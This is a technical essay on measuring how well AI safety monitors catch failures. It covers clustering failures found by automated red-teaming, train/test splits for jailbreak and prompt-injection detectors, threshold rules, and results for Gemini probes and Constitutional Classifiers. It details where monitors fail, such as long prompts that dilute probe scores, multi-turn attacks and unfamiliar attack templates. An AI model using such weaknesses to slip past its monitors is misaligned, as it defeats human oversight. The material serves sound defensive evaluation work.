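- One failed run can contain several errors, and the system builds new tasks around earlier failures. A withheld failure may therefore have close relatives among those that shaped the description, which withholding whole families would prevent.

A human check avoids the second of these problems. Two annotators saw 30 withheld failures, each with its assigned description and a similar one from another group, without knowing which was which. On average, they accepted the assigned description in 90.0% of cases and rejected the similar one in 83.3%. The descriptions are therefore mostly accurate, but annotators did not rule out the similar one about one time in six.

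ProbeAgent also tests a suspected trigger by building new tasks that keep it but change the subject, data or output format, then running the same agent on them. For example, if an agent finished a calculation but never saved the report, a new task might ask it to run a database query and save the result. ProbeAgent attributes an error to the agent's general behaviour if it runs at least three new tasks and the error recurs in at least two thirds of them.

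Of 119 explanations that reached this stage, 25 had fewer than three new tasks. Among the remaining 94, the error recurred often enough to count as general behaviour in 20 cases and less often in 26. In the other 48 it never recurred, so about half of these plausible explanations predicted no new failures. Some may have been right about a cause that operates only in the original setting, but a developer should not treat a convincing explanation as an established failure mode. A stricter test would also check that the error disappears when the trigger is removed.

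### Cluster size reflects search effort

A cluster of four failures may be as big a problem as a cluster of 160. A search overrepresents the inputs it tries most often, so the larger cluster may be larger only because the search kept returning to it.

ProbeLLM and ProbeAgent are both designed to return to failures they have already found. ProbeLLM alternates between looking for new topics and making small variations on earlier questions, and it favours questions whose variations have often led to failures. ProbeAgent schedules three new tasks for each newly observed type of failure. A campaign might make 90 tries at one failure mode and 10 at another. If the two modes are equally common in use and the system fails on half of all tries at either, the campaign will find about 45 failures of the first and 5 of the second.

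The number of groups also depends on the search. Across 16 of ProbeAgent's campaigns, five seed tasks accounted for about 94% of the groups. The campaign against GLM-5 found 72 failures in 35 groups, and the campaign against its successor GLM-5.2 found 11 failures in 6 groups, but the two campaigns did not use the same tasks. When Huang and colleagues ran both models on a fixed set of tasks, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.45). With only 18 trials per model, that comparison could have missed a real difference, but the group counts can't be used in its place. Huang and colleagues warn that such counts "reflect the tasks and depth reached during discovery".

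The same caution applies to a result from ProbeLLM. Across 12 target models, the number of clusters rose with the error rate (a correlation of 0.864). Each model faced the same number of tests, so a model that failed more often gave HDBSCAN more points, and more points can yield more clusters even if the failures are no more varied. Weaker models may still fail in more varied ways, which is how Huang and colleagues interpret the correlation.

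### Effective sample size

The size of a cluster does affect how precisely the developer can estimate recall within it, though by less than the count suggests. Failures in one group tend to resemble each other, so a safeguard that catches one will often catch the rest. If n failures fall into groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes (flagged or missed) of two failures in the same group, the collection carries about as much information about overall recall as

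n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent failures. For 50 failures in 10 groups of 5, with a correlation of 0.5,

n_eff = 50 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 50 / 3 ≈ 17.

At a recall of 90%, a correlation of 0.5 means that if the safeguard misses one failure, it has a 55% chance of missing another from the same group, compared with 10% for a failure from a different group. The standard error of the estimated recall is then 7.3 percentage points, but a developer who treated the 50 failures as independent would report 4.2.

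Finding more variations of the same failures adds little. At the same correlation, 500 failures in 10 groups of 50 are equivalent to about 20 independent failures, and larger groups could not raise the total above 10/0.5 = 20. The same 500 failures spread over 100 groups of 5 would be equivalent to 167. Once a campaign has found several examples of a failure mode, looking for a new mode is therefore more useful than collecting more examples.

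The formula is an approximation because real groups differ in size, and the correlation has to be estimated from the groups. This loss comes on top of the loss from reweighting, which reduced the 200 failures in the invented example to the equivalent of 71 even though they were independent.

### Clusters in data without any

Clustering algorithms can find groups where none exist. Suppose we draw 200 scores from a single normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and split them at the median. The averages of the two halves differ by about 1.6, and an ordinary test for a difference in means gives a t-statistic of about 19, where anything above 2 usually counts as significant. Splitting at the median guarantees a difference, so the difference isn't evidence that the scores came from two distributions.

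Gao, Bien and Witten (2022) demonstrated the problem by simulation in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*. They generated 2,000 datasets of pure noise, each with 100 observations of two features. They divided each dataset into three clusters using hierarchical clustering, which starts with every observation on its own and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. They then tested whether two randomly chosen clusters had different means. Since all the observations had the same true mean, a valid test at the 5% level should have reported a difference in 5% of the datasets, but the ordinary test reported one far more often.

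This is another case of double dipping, and the usual remedy of splitting the sample does not work. Gao and colleagues clustered one part of a sample, assigned each observation in the other part to the cluster of its nearest neighbours, and ran the ordinary test only on that second part. The false positives remained. In the example with 200 scores, if the developer split a fresh sample at the median of the first, the two halves would again differ by about 1.6, because the test compares the same scores that were used to place each case in a half.

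A check in *FailureScope* has a similar weakness. Saban wanted to show that a silhouette of 0.140, from a rerun with 23 clusters, was not due to chance. He shuffled each model's passes and failures among the tasks 1,000 times and recalculated the score, and no shuffled dataset scored as high. But he kept the original cluster labels because rerunning the clustering 1,000 times would have taken too much computation. Those labels had been fitted to the real data, so the real data would have had an advantage even if it contained no distinct groups. A fair comparison would recluster each shuffled dataset.

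### Tests that allow for the clustering

Gao and colleagues correct the test by considering only datasets that would have produced the same two clusters. Among these, they calculate how often the clusters' means would differ by at least the observed amount if the true means were equal. To make this computable, they hold almost everything about the data fixed and vary only the distance between the two clusters. They rerun the clustering at different distances and record which ones produce the same clusters.

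In their illustration, the observed distance is 4 and the clusters reappear at any distance of 2.8 or more. With D for the distance that chance would produce between two fixed groups with equal means, the corrected p-value is

p = P(D ≥ 4) / P(D ≥ 2.8).

The ordinary test uses only the numerator. If chance gave a distance of at least 4 in one of every million datasets and of at least 2.8 in two of every million, the ordinary p-value would be one in a million. The corrected p-value would be the ratio of the two probabilities, 0.5.

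The guarantee assumes that the observations are independent and normally distributed, and that the features are uncorrelated and have the same variance. The basic version also requires a known variance. Holding so much of the data fixed makes the test less likely to detect real differences.

Wu, Bien and Panigrahi (2026), in *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence*, add a little randomness to the clustering itself. Their algorithm picks each merge at random, with probability proportional to exp(−d/τ*), instead of always merging the two closest groups. Here d is the distance between the groups and τ* is a small fraction, such as 0.1, of the average distance over all possible merges. With a fraction of 0.1, three possible merges with distances of 1.0, 1.1 and 3.0 have probabilities of about 64%, 36% and nearly zero. Real clusters mostly still form, but when two merges have similar distances,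 the algorithm may pick either one.

Because the probabilities are known, Wu and colleagues can calculate a valid p-value for every merge, given all the merges before it. The method works with any common measure of distance between groups and does not require knowing the variance. In their simulations, it detected real differences substantially more often than earlier corrected tests. It can also estimate the number of clusters while limiting the probability of reporting too many.

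Neither method fits failures found by search well. Variations on one seed are not independent, and we shouldn't expect numbers computed from text or activations to be normally distributed with equal variances. Both methods are also built for hierarchical clustering, whereas ProbeLLM and FailureScope use HDBSCAN. For failure modes, experiments like ProbeAgent's are usually more practical, because they test a group's supposed cause on new inputs without assuming anything about the data's distribution.

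### A separate threshold for each cluster

False clusters do damage when a monitor has a separate threshold for each one. Suppose a developer clusters only the mode A failures, using the activations that a probe reads, and the algorithm splits them in half at a score of 3. If the developer then sets a threshold for each half to catch 90% of its failures, the thresholds are about 1.36 for the lower half and 3.13 for the upper half.

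The same cut assigns new cases to the two halves, so the safeguard passes a case that scores 3.1 but flags one that scores 1.5. Overall recall on mode A is 90%, the same as with the single threshold of 1.72, but the safeguard flags about 9% of harmless cases instead of 4%. Testing on fresh failures would not reveal the mistake, because recall would again be 90% in each half and their scores would again differ.

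To avoid this, the developer can define the groups without using the monitor's scores or the activations behind them, for example by describing each method of attack in writing. The developer can then assign fresh failures to groups using only those descriptions, and fairly test whether the monitor scores the groups differently. The test should count effective failures rather than raw ones. Even if the scores differ, the test cannot prove that the groups have different causes. If the scores do not differ, there is no reason to give the groups different thresholds.

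## Splitting the failures into fitting and test sets

Measured recall depends on how much the test failures differ from the failures used to build the safeguard. If a developer splits one collection at random, most test failures will be closely related to failures in the fitting set. Stricter splits keep related failures in the same set.

### Five kinds of split

The table runs from the weakest split to the strongest.

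| What the developer holds out | What good recall on it supports | What both sides may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Random rows | The safeguard catches more cases from the same collection | Near-copies of one prompt |
| Unique prompts | It catches new requests attacked in the same way | Attack templates and formatting |
| Failure modes | It catches a kind of failure missing from the fitting data, if the same search can find it | Seeds, search method and judge |
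| Attack methods or source datasets | It catches failures from a method or source missing from the fitting data | Underlying requests and harmless cases |
| A separate campaign by another team | It catches failures that other people find on their own | Published jailbreaks that both teams know |

Assigning failures to the fitting and test sets at random doesn't keep the sets separate, because adversarial searches produce variations of the same prompt. If a search returned five versions of one prompt, a random half-and-half split would put versions in both sets 94% of the time.

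Removing near-duplicates helps only if the developer compares the features that attacks share, such as the underlying request or the attack template. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors, found that the prompts in one released set of attacks shared a single underlying request and differed mainly in the suffix added to it. The study therefore introduced a new version with 850 different requests, but these all use the same attack template, so a monitor could do well on unseen requests just by recognising the template.

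The same request can also appear in different forms across datasets. Kramár and colleagues tested their Gemini probes on harmful requests buried in very long prompts. Of the 2,147 prompts they had, 1,711 contained a harmful request that matched one in the short training prompts. They excluded these, leaving 436.

Many attack methods start from the same public lists of harmful requests, so holding out a method doesn't solve this problem. The developer can hold out both the method and the requests by testing on a new method applied to new requests.

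If the test set comes from a separate campaign by another team, its seeds and the testers' habits differ from those behind the fitting set, and usually the tools do too. The second team has to keep the attempts that the safeguard blocked, because if it records only the ones that got through, measured recall will be zero. Even this split can't measure recall on failures that occur in real use.

### Setting test campaigns aside before clustering

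The clustering must exclude failures from a test campaign, just as it excludes the withheld failures used to check the group descriptions. Otherwise the test failures affect the number of groups, their boundaries and their descriptions.

This matters most for new kinds of failure. Suppose a second team finds ten failures unlike any from the first campaign. If the developer clusters both campaigns together, the ten may form their own group, which the developer can then describe or even give a threshold. A new kind of failure that appeared in use would have no such group, so the test would be too easy.

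Once the groups and thresholds are final, someone who cannot see the monitor's scores matches each test failure to the written group descriptions, and must be allowed to answer "none of these." If the safeguard sorts cases into groups to apply different thresholds, the test should also use that automatic sorting, because sorting mistakes affect recall.

Overall recall should include failures that match no description. In the invented example, suppose the developer deleted the four mode C failures as noise and has descriptions only for modes A and B. A second campaign returns 70 failures of mode A, 20 of mode B and 10 of mode C. At a threshold of 2.33, expected recall is 66% on the 90 failures that match a description and 61% on all 100. The developer should report the 61% and state that a tenth of the new failures matched no description.

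To hold out a failure mode, the developer first has to cluster the failures from the fitting campaigns, then leave out one group at a time. This is useful for comparing designs during development, but the held-out failures have already influenced the groups, so the final test should use the separate campaign.

### Holding out whole datasets

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much the choice of split matters for probes that detect malicious prompts. He combined 18 public datasets into a set of about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The datasets cover harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract passwords, and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material such as emails or tool output. He trained a simple linear probe on the activations of each of four open-weight models.

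The usual test, cross-validation, divides all the prompts at random into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation trains on every dataset but one and tests on the one left out. Fomin merged two datasets that used the same password game, so there were 17 rounds.

He compared the results by AUC, here the share of pairs in which a malicious prompt outscores a harmless one.

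| Model | AUC in cross-validation | AUC with whole datasets held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For Llama, the share of pairs that the probe ranks wrongly rises from 0.4% to 8.8%. This increase does not show up on an ordinary held-out test set, where the AUC is 0.997, because the test prompts come from the same datasets as the training prompts.

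Six datasets came with official test sets, so a comparison is possible for each. The figures are accuracies for the Llama probe. The two columns use different samples of prompts from each dataset, so small differences mean little.

| Dataset | Other prompts from it in training | Whole dataset held out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav (mixed) | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap (all malicious) | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
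| Qualifire (mixed) | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron emails (all harmless) | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset (mixed) | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard (mixed) | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

When a dataset contains only attacks or only benign prompts, accuracy on it determines the recall or the false positive rate. Recall on Mosscap's password attacks fell from 99.5% to 79.4%, and the false positive rate on Enron's office emails rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. A developer who trusted the ordinary test would have underestimated both missed attacks and false alarms.

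### Shortcuts and failed remedies

Part of the explanation may be that the probes learn to recognise datasets. Eleven of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognising that a prompt came from one of them is enough to label it. A classifier trained to identify a prompt's dataset was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

To look for such shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A probe gives each feature a weight. For feature j, he compared its weight w in the full probe with its weight after leaving out each dataset i, and took the smallest ratio:

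retention = minimum over i of [w without dataset i / w with all datasets].

A feature whose weight depends on one dataset has low retention. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) had retention below 0.5 on Llama and 22 (44%) did on Gemma. The cutoff of 0.5 is somewhat arbitrary, and the Llama figure would be 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7.

Removing the 14 features barely changed the AUC, apparently because other features carried the same information, and Fomin does not claim that the 14 features cause the gap. Some of the gap probably arises because leaving out a dataset can also leave out the only examples of a certain attack, so a probe may do badly even if it didn't rely on any shortcut.

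He also tried seven standard remedies, including training the probe against a second network that predicts the dataset, giving more weight to small datasets, balancing the classes, and deleting the activation directions that best predict the dataset. The remedies changed average accuracy on held-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 percentage points. Deleting the dataset directions lowered accuracy the most, whereas deleting the same number of random directions had almost no effect. The directions that identify datasets therefore seem to overlap with those that identify attacks. He did not tune every remedy exhaustively, so a better-tuned version of one might help more.

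Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation also leaks information between training and test sets. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain plain harmful requests, and when one was in the training set, the probe caught an average of 71.1% of the prompts in the other. When Fomin left out both, recall fell to 44.6%. About 10.5% of prompts also had exact copies in another dataset. These were all harmless prompts, so the measured false positive rates may be slightly too low even with whole datasets held out.

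### Results at a fixed false positive rate

A good AUC does not guarantee good recall at a usable threshold, so Fomin also reports recall at three false positive rates, again holding out whole datasets.

| False positive rate | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Injections in emails, code or tables | Injections in tool responses | Password extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 24.3% | 11.5% |
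| 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 87.9% | 54.1% |
| 4.4% | 67.0% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 94.5% | 63.4% |

A safeguard on ordinary traffic needs a low false positive rate, and at 0.4% the probe misses more than half of the attacks of each type. The study does not report the cross-validation recalls at that rate, so we can't tell how much of the loss in recall comes from the change of split.

Even these recalls depend on data that a developer would not have. Fomin set each threshold using the scores of harmless prompts from the held-out datasets, which guarantees the stated false positive rate on average. A threshold set on other data could miss that rate badly. At a threshold of 0.5, the false positive rate was 0.4% on Dolly, a set of everyday instructions, and 17.4% on the Enron emails. The threshold with the best F1 score, which balances recall against the share of alarms that are correct, ranged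 from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets.

To test a threshold directly, one would freeze it and then apply it to each held-out dataset. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes an evaluation called Gate AI that works this way. It uses a single threshold at a low false positive rate and removes duplicates across datasets.

### Holding out the harmless cases too

Holding out an attack family sometimes makes almost no difference. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tested a detector that flags attempts to make a model reveal its hidden instructions. It held out each of four attack families in turn, and the detector caught an average of 99.98% of the attacks in the held-out family, with no false positives.

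Because the families share a goal, what the detector learned from three of them may apply to the fourth. But the study randomly split harmless prompts from a single pool, so a detector that had learned to recognise that pool and flag everything else would have produced the same result.

Harmless cases from a new source can distinguish between these explanations. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) fits detectors on three public datasets and tests them on others. One of its test sets includes harmless prompts with wording typical of attacks, which exposes detectors that react to suspicious words.

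### The Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues used different kinds of data to choose the threshold and to test it. No prompt appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets, which also differed in source and format. The ordinary traffic for training came from one Google product, and the ordinary traffic for validation and testing came from another. The harmless short test prompts were all about coding, and none of the harmless validation prompts were.

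Each probe's threshold was chosen using only short prompts. The tests added long prompts, conversations with several turns, known jailbreaks and rewritten attacks. The effect of length depended on how a probe combined the scores of individual tokens.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
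| Attention-weighted average | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Sum of 20 maximum scores | 9.51% | 0.0% | 1.12% | 82.14% |
| Selected probe | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |

Averaging scores over all tokens dilutes a short malicious request among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens, so the prompt's score drops below the threshold. Taking the maximum has the opposite problem, because a longer text has more chances for a harmless token to score high. The selected probe averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. All four probes looked usable on short prompts, and a test set that resembled the validation set would not have shown that three of them fail on long prompts.

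The selected probe still performed much worse under other changes. It missed 26.25% of attacks spread over several turns, about three times its miss rate on short attacks. The training data had only 41 such multi-turn conversations, and the validation data used to set the threshold had none.

Kramár and colleagues disclose that the separation was not perfect. An automated search for better probe designs received feedback from some long prompts, although the main evaluation reserved long prompts for testing. For the cascade of a probe and a language model, they plotted test results over a range of thresholds. They also changed the weight on missed attacks once, after the first choice led to very high miss rates. Each step let the test results influence the design somewhat, though probably much less than choosing the main threshold on the test data would have.

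### A frozen threshold on unseen integrations

Dingeto and Leeney (2026), in *AgentRedBench*, tested a small text classifier that reads what tools return to an AI agent and blocks responses with planted instructions. The tools belong to 24 integrations, which are outside services such as Gmail or Slack. The researchers fixed the threshold at 0.5, which gave the best F1 score on validation data, and then tested the classifier on four integrations that they had left out of the attack training data.

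The classifier caught 132 of 133 attacks there (99.2%) and flagged none of 110 harmless responses. They held out other things as well.

| Missing from training | Recall |
|---|---|
| Four integrations | 99.2% |
| One of three attack types | 81.7% to 88.6% |
| Attacks written by Gemini-3-flash | 90.0% |
| Attacks written by GPT-5.4-mini | 85.5% |

The first row is the least demanding test because the same two Claude models wrote the attacks for both the training and the unseen integrations. Against attackers with other tools, a safeguard's results should be closer to those in the last two rows. Dingeto and Leeney also filtered all the attacks the same way, keeping only scenarios in which an attack had at least partly succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5.

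The researchers split the harmless responses by scenario, not by integration, so the zero false positives apply only to integrations that also appeared in the fitting set. With 110 cases, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 2.7%.

One of their failed designs shows how a leak can remain even with a strict split. They gave the classifier the user's request along with the tool's response, and it reached 100% recall with no false positives on held-out data. When they swapped the requests, the classifier flagged 80% of harmless responses paired with requests from attack scenarios, and its recall dropped to 60% on attacks paired with requests from harmless scenarios. It had learned which collection the request came from. Holding out integrations could not reveal this, because requests predicted the label in both the fitting and test sets.

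### The cost of strong splits

Strong splits, such as holding out whole datasets, leave few independent units to test on. Six of Fomin's datasets contain only attacks, 23,120 in total. When each was held out in turn, the Llama probe's recall at a threshold of 0.5 was 98.9%, 90.8%, 79.4%, 71.4%, 55.8% and 42.8%.

If we treat all 23,120 attacks as independent, overall recall is 75% with a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. That margin answers a question about these six datasets only. For new datasets, the sample size is six. The average of the six recalls is 73%, their standard deviation is 21 points, and the 95% margin of error for the mean is

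2.57 × 21 / √6 ≈ 22 points.

Average recall over datasets of this kind could therefore be anywhere from 51% to 95%. Recall on a single new dataset is even less certain and could be anywhere from about 14% to 100%. These ranges assume that the six datasets are like random draws from a larger population and that recalls are roughly normally distributed, which is optimistic for a handful of public benchmarks. More attacks from the same six sources would not narrow the ranges much, for the same reason that a large cluster adds little effective sample size.

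A developer can compare designs with a weaker split, leaving out one method at a time within the fitting campaigns, and save the strongest split, a single untouched campaign, for testing the final design. Reporting recall for each held-out method also helps, because the 73% average hides the 42.8% recall on one of them.

### Refitting after the test

Critics of strong splits can object that leaving a known failure mode out of the fitting data weakens the safeguard and exposes users to a preventable risk. The loss can be large. Kramár and colleagues' attention probe for Gemini missed 87.88% of long attacks when they trained it on short prompts and 1.34% when they included long ones, though training cost 22 times as much.

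The objection is right about the safeguard that users get, but the developer can test a different version. The developer can fit the threshold without the held-out failures, test it on them, record the result, and then refit on all the failures before release. The result then measures how well the fitting procedure handles a kind of failure it was not given, rather than how well the released safeguard performs.

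In the invented example, a threshold of 1.36 catches 90% of the 200 found failures and flags 8.7% of harmless cases. A second team then finds 50 failures, all of mode C, and the safeguard catches 18 of them (36%). The developer adds the 50 to the collection and refits the threshold for 90% recall, which lowers it to 0.67. The safeguard now catches about 63% of mode C failures, but it flags 25% of harmless cases.

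Part of the old result still holds if only the threshold has changed. The new threshold is lower, so 36% is still a cautious estimate for mode C. The old false positive rate is now too low, and the developer has to measure it again on fresh harmless traffic, which is usually easy to get. Raising the threshold would have the reverse effect. If the developer retrains the probe, every score can change, and neither old figure is a bound on its new value.

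The same 50 failures helped to set the new threshold, so the 63% is not a test result. The second campaign is now part of the fitting data, and testing the released safeguard on an unfamiliar kind of failure requires another campaign. If the developer also changes the design in response to the test, for instance by adding a new type of probe, the recorded result no longer describes the fitting procedure either.

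## Setting the threshold

In earlier examples, the developer either held the false positive rate at 1%, which gave a threshold of 2.33, or caught 90% of the found failures, which gave 1.36. Other rules assign a weight to each kind of error or set a target for each failure mode. Applied to the scores in the invented example, the main rules give thresholds from 2.33 down to −0.28.

### The main rules

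FPR(τ) is the false positive rate at threshold τ, Rₖ(τ) is recall on failure mode k, and sₖ is that mode's share of the found failures.

- Fixed false positive rate: take the lowest τ with FPR(τ) ≤ α.
- Fixed recall on found failures: take the highest τ with Σ sₖ × Rₖ(τ) ≥ r. To keep the most heavily searched mode from dominating, the developer can replace sₖ with 1/K, where K is the number of modes.
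- Lowest expected cost: take the τ that minimises a × (1 − π) × FPR(τ) + b × π × [1 − Σ sₖ × Rₖ(τ)]. Here π is the share of cases in use that are failures, a is the cost of a false alarm and b is the cost of a missed failure.
- Minimum recall in every mode: take the highest τ with Rₖ(τ) ≥ r for every k.

The table applies the rules to the invented example, with α = 1% and r = 90%. For the cost rule, one case in 1,000 is a failure, and missing a failure is as bad as 500 false alarms.

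| Rule | Threshold | False positive rate | Recall on found failures | Recall in use | Recall on mode C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% false positives | 2.33 | 1% | 67% | 50% | 9% |
| Lowest cost | 1.65 | 5% | 85% | 70% | 26% |
| 90% recall, found failures pooled | 1.36 | 8.7% | 90% | 77% | 36% |
| 90% average recall, modes weighted equally | 0.32 | 37% | 98% | 93% | 75% |
| 90% recall in every mode | −0.28 | 61% | 99.6% | 98% | 90% |

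Pooling the found failures makes the 90% target mostly a target for mode A, because 80% of those failures belong to mode A. Equal weights remove the influence of search effort, but they don't match the mix of failures in use. A developer who knew that mix could set the threshold at 0.62, which would give 90% recall in use with 27% false positives. Equal weights are too cautious here because they give mode C a third of the weight, but it makes up only a fifth of failures in use. If mode C made up half of them, equal weights would not be cautious enough.

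The mix of failures has little effect on the threshold chosen by the cost rule. Using the true mix would lower the threshold from 1.65 to 1.54 and the total cost per 1,000 cases from the equivalent of about 200 false alarms to 199. But a developer judging by the found failures would expect a cost of only 125. The frequency of failures affects the threshold much more. If failures are ten times rarer, the rule raises the threshold to 2.50 and recall in use drops to 45%. The developer can't estimate that frequency, π, from the search and needs another source for it.

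Kramár and colleagues used a version of the cost rule for their Gemini probes. They minimised a weighted sum of the false positive rate and the miss rate on validation data, giving the most weight to false alarms on ordinary harmless prompts. Each weight in such a sum reflects both how bad the error is and how common the cases are in which it can occur. Under the cost rule above, a miss is 500 times as bad as a false positive, but the false positive rate gets about twice the weight of the miss rate because harmless cases are so much more common.

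All these rules assume that a failure caught at one threshold is also caught at any lower one. This assumption can be false if an alarm has to come at the right moment. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) gives credit only for alarms within a certain part of a harmful conversation, so a lower threshold can lose credit by triggering the alarm too early. Compared with a threshold fixed beforehand on harmless conversations, the one that maximised this credit was sometimes stricter and caught fewer attacks.

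### From a formula to a sample

A developer has a sample of harmless cases, not a formula for their scores. To hold the false positive rate at α, one can sort n harmless scores from lowest to highest and put the threshold at the score of rank

k = ⌈(n + 1) × (1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. *SwarmReconGuard* (2026), a method for detecting groups of AI agents that jointly scout a network, uses this rule with 299 harmless streams of traffic and α = 1%. The rank is 297, so the threshold is the third-highest score. If a new harmless stream is exchangeable with the old ones, it is equally likely to take any of 300 places in the ranking. Three of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 1%.

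Each stream contributes only its highest score, so the 1% applies to one alarm decision per stream, not to every request in it. The sample size limits how strict the target can be. With n harmless streams, the lowest rate this rule can guarantee is 1/(n + 1), so a target of 0.1% requires at least 999 of them.

The 1% is an average over possible samples, and any one sample can give a threshold that is too high or too low. In *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision--Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026), a target of 5% produced actual rates between 2.4% and 8.6% across 20 random splits of the data. A developer who cannot accept that much variation needs a confidence bound on the false positive rate as well as an average.

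### A mode that the score does not separate

The last two rows of the rules table are useless for most products, since no company would block 37% or 61% of its harmless traffic. Mode C is the reason. Its average score is only one standard deviation above that of harmless cases, and no choice of threshold changes that distance. For normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, the distance needed for a false positive rate α and a recall r is

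d = z(1 − α) + z(r),

where z(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. For 1% false positives and 90% recall, d = 2.33 + 1.28 = 3.61. Even mode A, at a distance of 3, falls short.

*Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families* (2026) makes the same point about malicious circuits hidden in computer chips. When a detector meets an unfamiliar family of circuits, lowering the threshold may recover some recall, but it cannot restore the detector's ability to rank malicious circuits above harmless ones. A minimum recall for every mode is still a useful diagnostic. If meeting that minimum requires an absurd threshold, the developer knows which mode needs a better monitor.

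### A separate detector for each mode

One remedy is to build a detector for each mode and raise an alarm if any of them fires, but each added detector can raise the false positive rate. If detector k flags a share αₖ of harmless cases, the combined rate is at most Σ αₖ, and it is 1 − Π(1 − αₖ) if the detectors' false alarms are independent. *Whetstones* (2026), a study of malware detection, scores each event on eight dimensions and sets each threshold no lower than the 99.5th percentile of harmless data. Each dimension can therefore flag up to 0.5% of harmless events, and all eight together up to 4%.

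Separate detectors help only if they use different scores. Three thresholds on the same score would flag exactly what the lowest one flags, so the effective threshold would again be −0.28, with 61% false positives. The developer could instead train new detectors for modes B and C. If each separated its mode as well as the existing score separates mode A, a threshold of 1.72 on all three detectors would catch at least 90% of every mode, with a combined false positive rate of at most 13%.

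For a combined rate of 1%, each detector could run at a third of that rate. Each threshold would then be 2.71, and recall would be about 61% on every mode. The separate detectors do worse on mode A, where the original score alone catches 75% at the same 1% rate, but they raise recall in use from 50% to 61%.

Dividing the budget gives the search a new way to influence the result. With a single score, the highest recall under a false positive limit always comes from the lowest threshold the limit allows, so the found failures have no influence on the threshold. With several detectors, they decide how to share out the limit. The division that catches the most found failures is:

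| | Share of found failures | False positives allowed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 80% | 0.80% | 72% |
| Detector B | 18% | 0.18% | 54% |
| Detector C | 2% | 0.01% | 26% |

Recall is 68% on the found failures but 57% in use, which is lower than it would be if the budget were split equally. Detector C would work as well as the others with the same budget, but it gets almost none because the search rarely found mode C.

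### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are models trained to block requests and answers that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes an early version whose thresholds were set mainly to stop attacks. Red-teamers spent more than 3,000 estimated hours on it, and none of their jailbreaks got it to answer all ten test questions in the required detail. But this version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the result is weak evidence of how well a usable version would resist attack.

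For a later version aimed at chemical weapons, Sharma and colleagues tried combinations of two thresholds, one for a classifier of inputs and one for a classifier of outputs. They kept the combination with the highest recall on a collection of jailbreak attempts, subject to three limits:

- at most 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots,
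- at most 5% false positives on single questions from WildChat,
- at most 5 points of extra refusals on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that tend to look harmful.

On 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's service, the system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. It blocked over 95% of 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from the training data. Those attempts were held out from training, but they appear to belong to the collection used to choose the thresholds. Two thresholds can't overfit much to thousands of attempts. Selection bias is the larger concern, because the attempts came from published methods, internal red-teaming and automatic rewriting of ten questions.

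*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares how well different classifiers stop attacks when each one's threshold is set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary traffic, taken from WildChat conversations. In the table, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

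| System | Refusals on Anthropic's traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Classifier that reads input and output together | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Final system, with a probe | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The first two systems had the same target refusal rate on WildChat, but the older one refused almost twice as much of Anthropic's traffic as the newer one. Equal rates on a public dataset therefore do not guarantee equal rates in use. The difference strengthens the case for the newer classifier, which had fewer vulnerabilities per attempt while refusing less. However, the vulnerability counts are small. If the two systems were equally robust, a split at least as favourable to the newer one as 13 to 2 would happen about one time in four.

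The two-stage cascade uses both kinds of anchor. A lightweight first classifier screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a better one. Cunningham and colleagues set the second threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, but they set the first to flag the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. This is reasonable because a false alarm at the first stage only uses some computation, whereas the second classifier never sees an exchange that the first one misses. In the invented example, a first stage with a threshold of 1.36 would send only 8.7% of harmless cases onward, but it would miss 23% of failures in use, including 64% of mode C failures, however good the second stage was.

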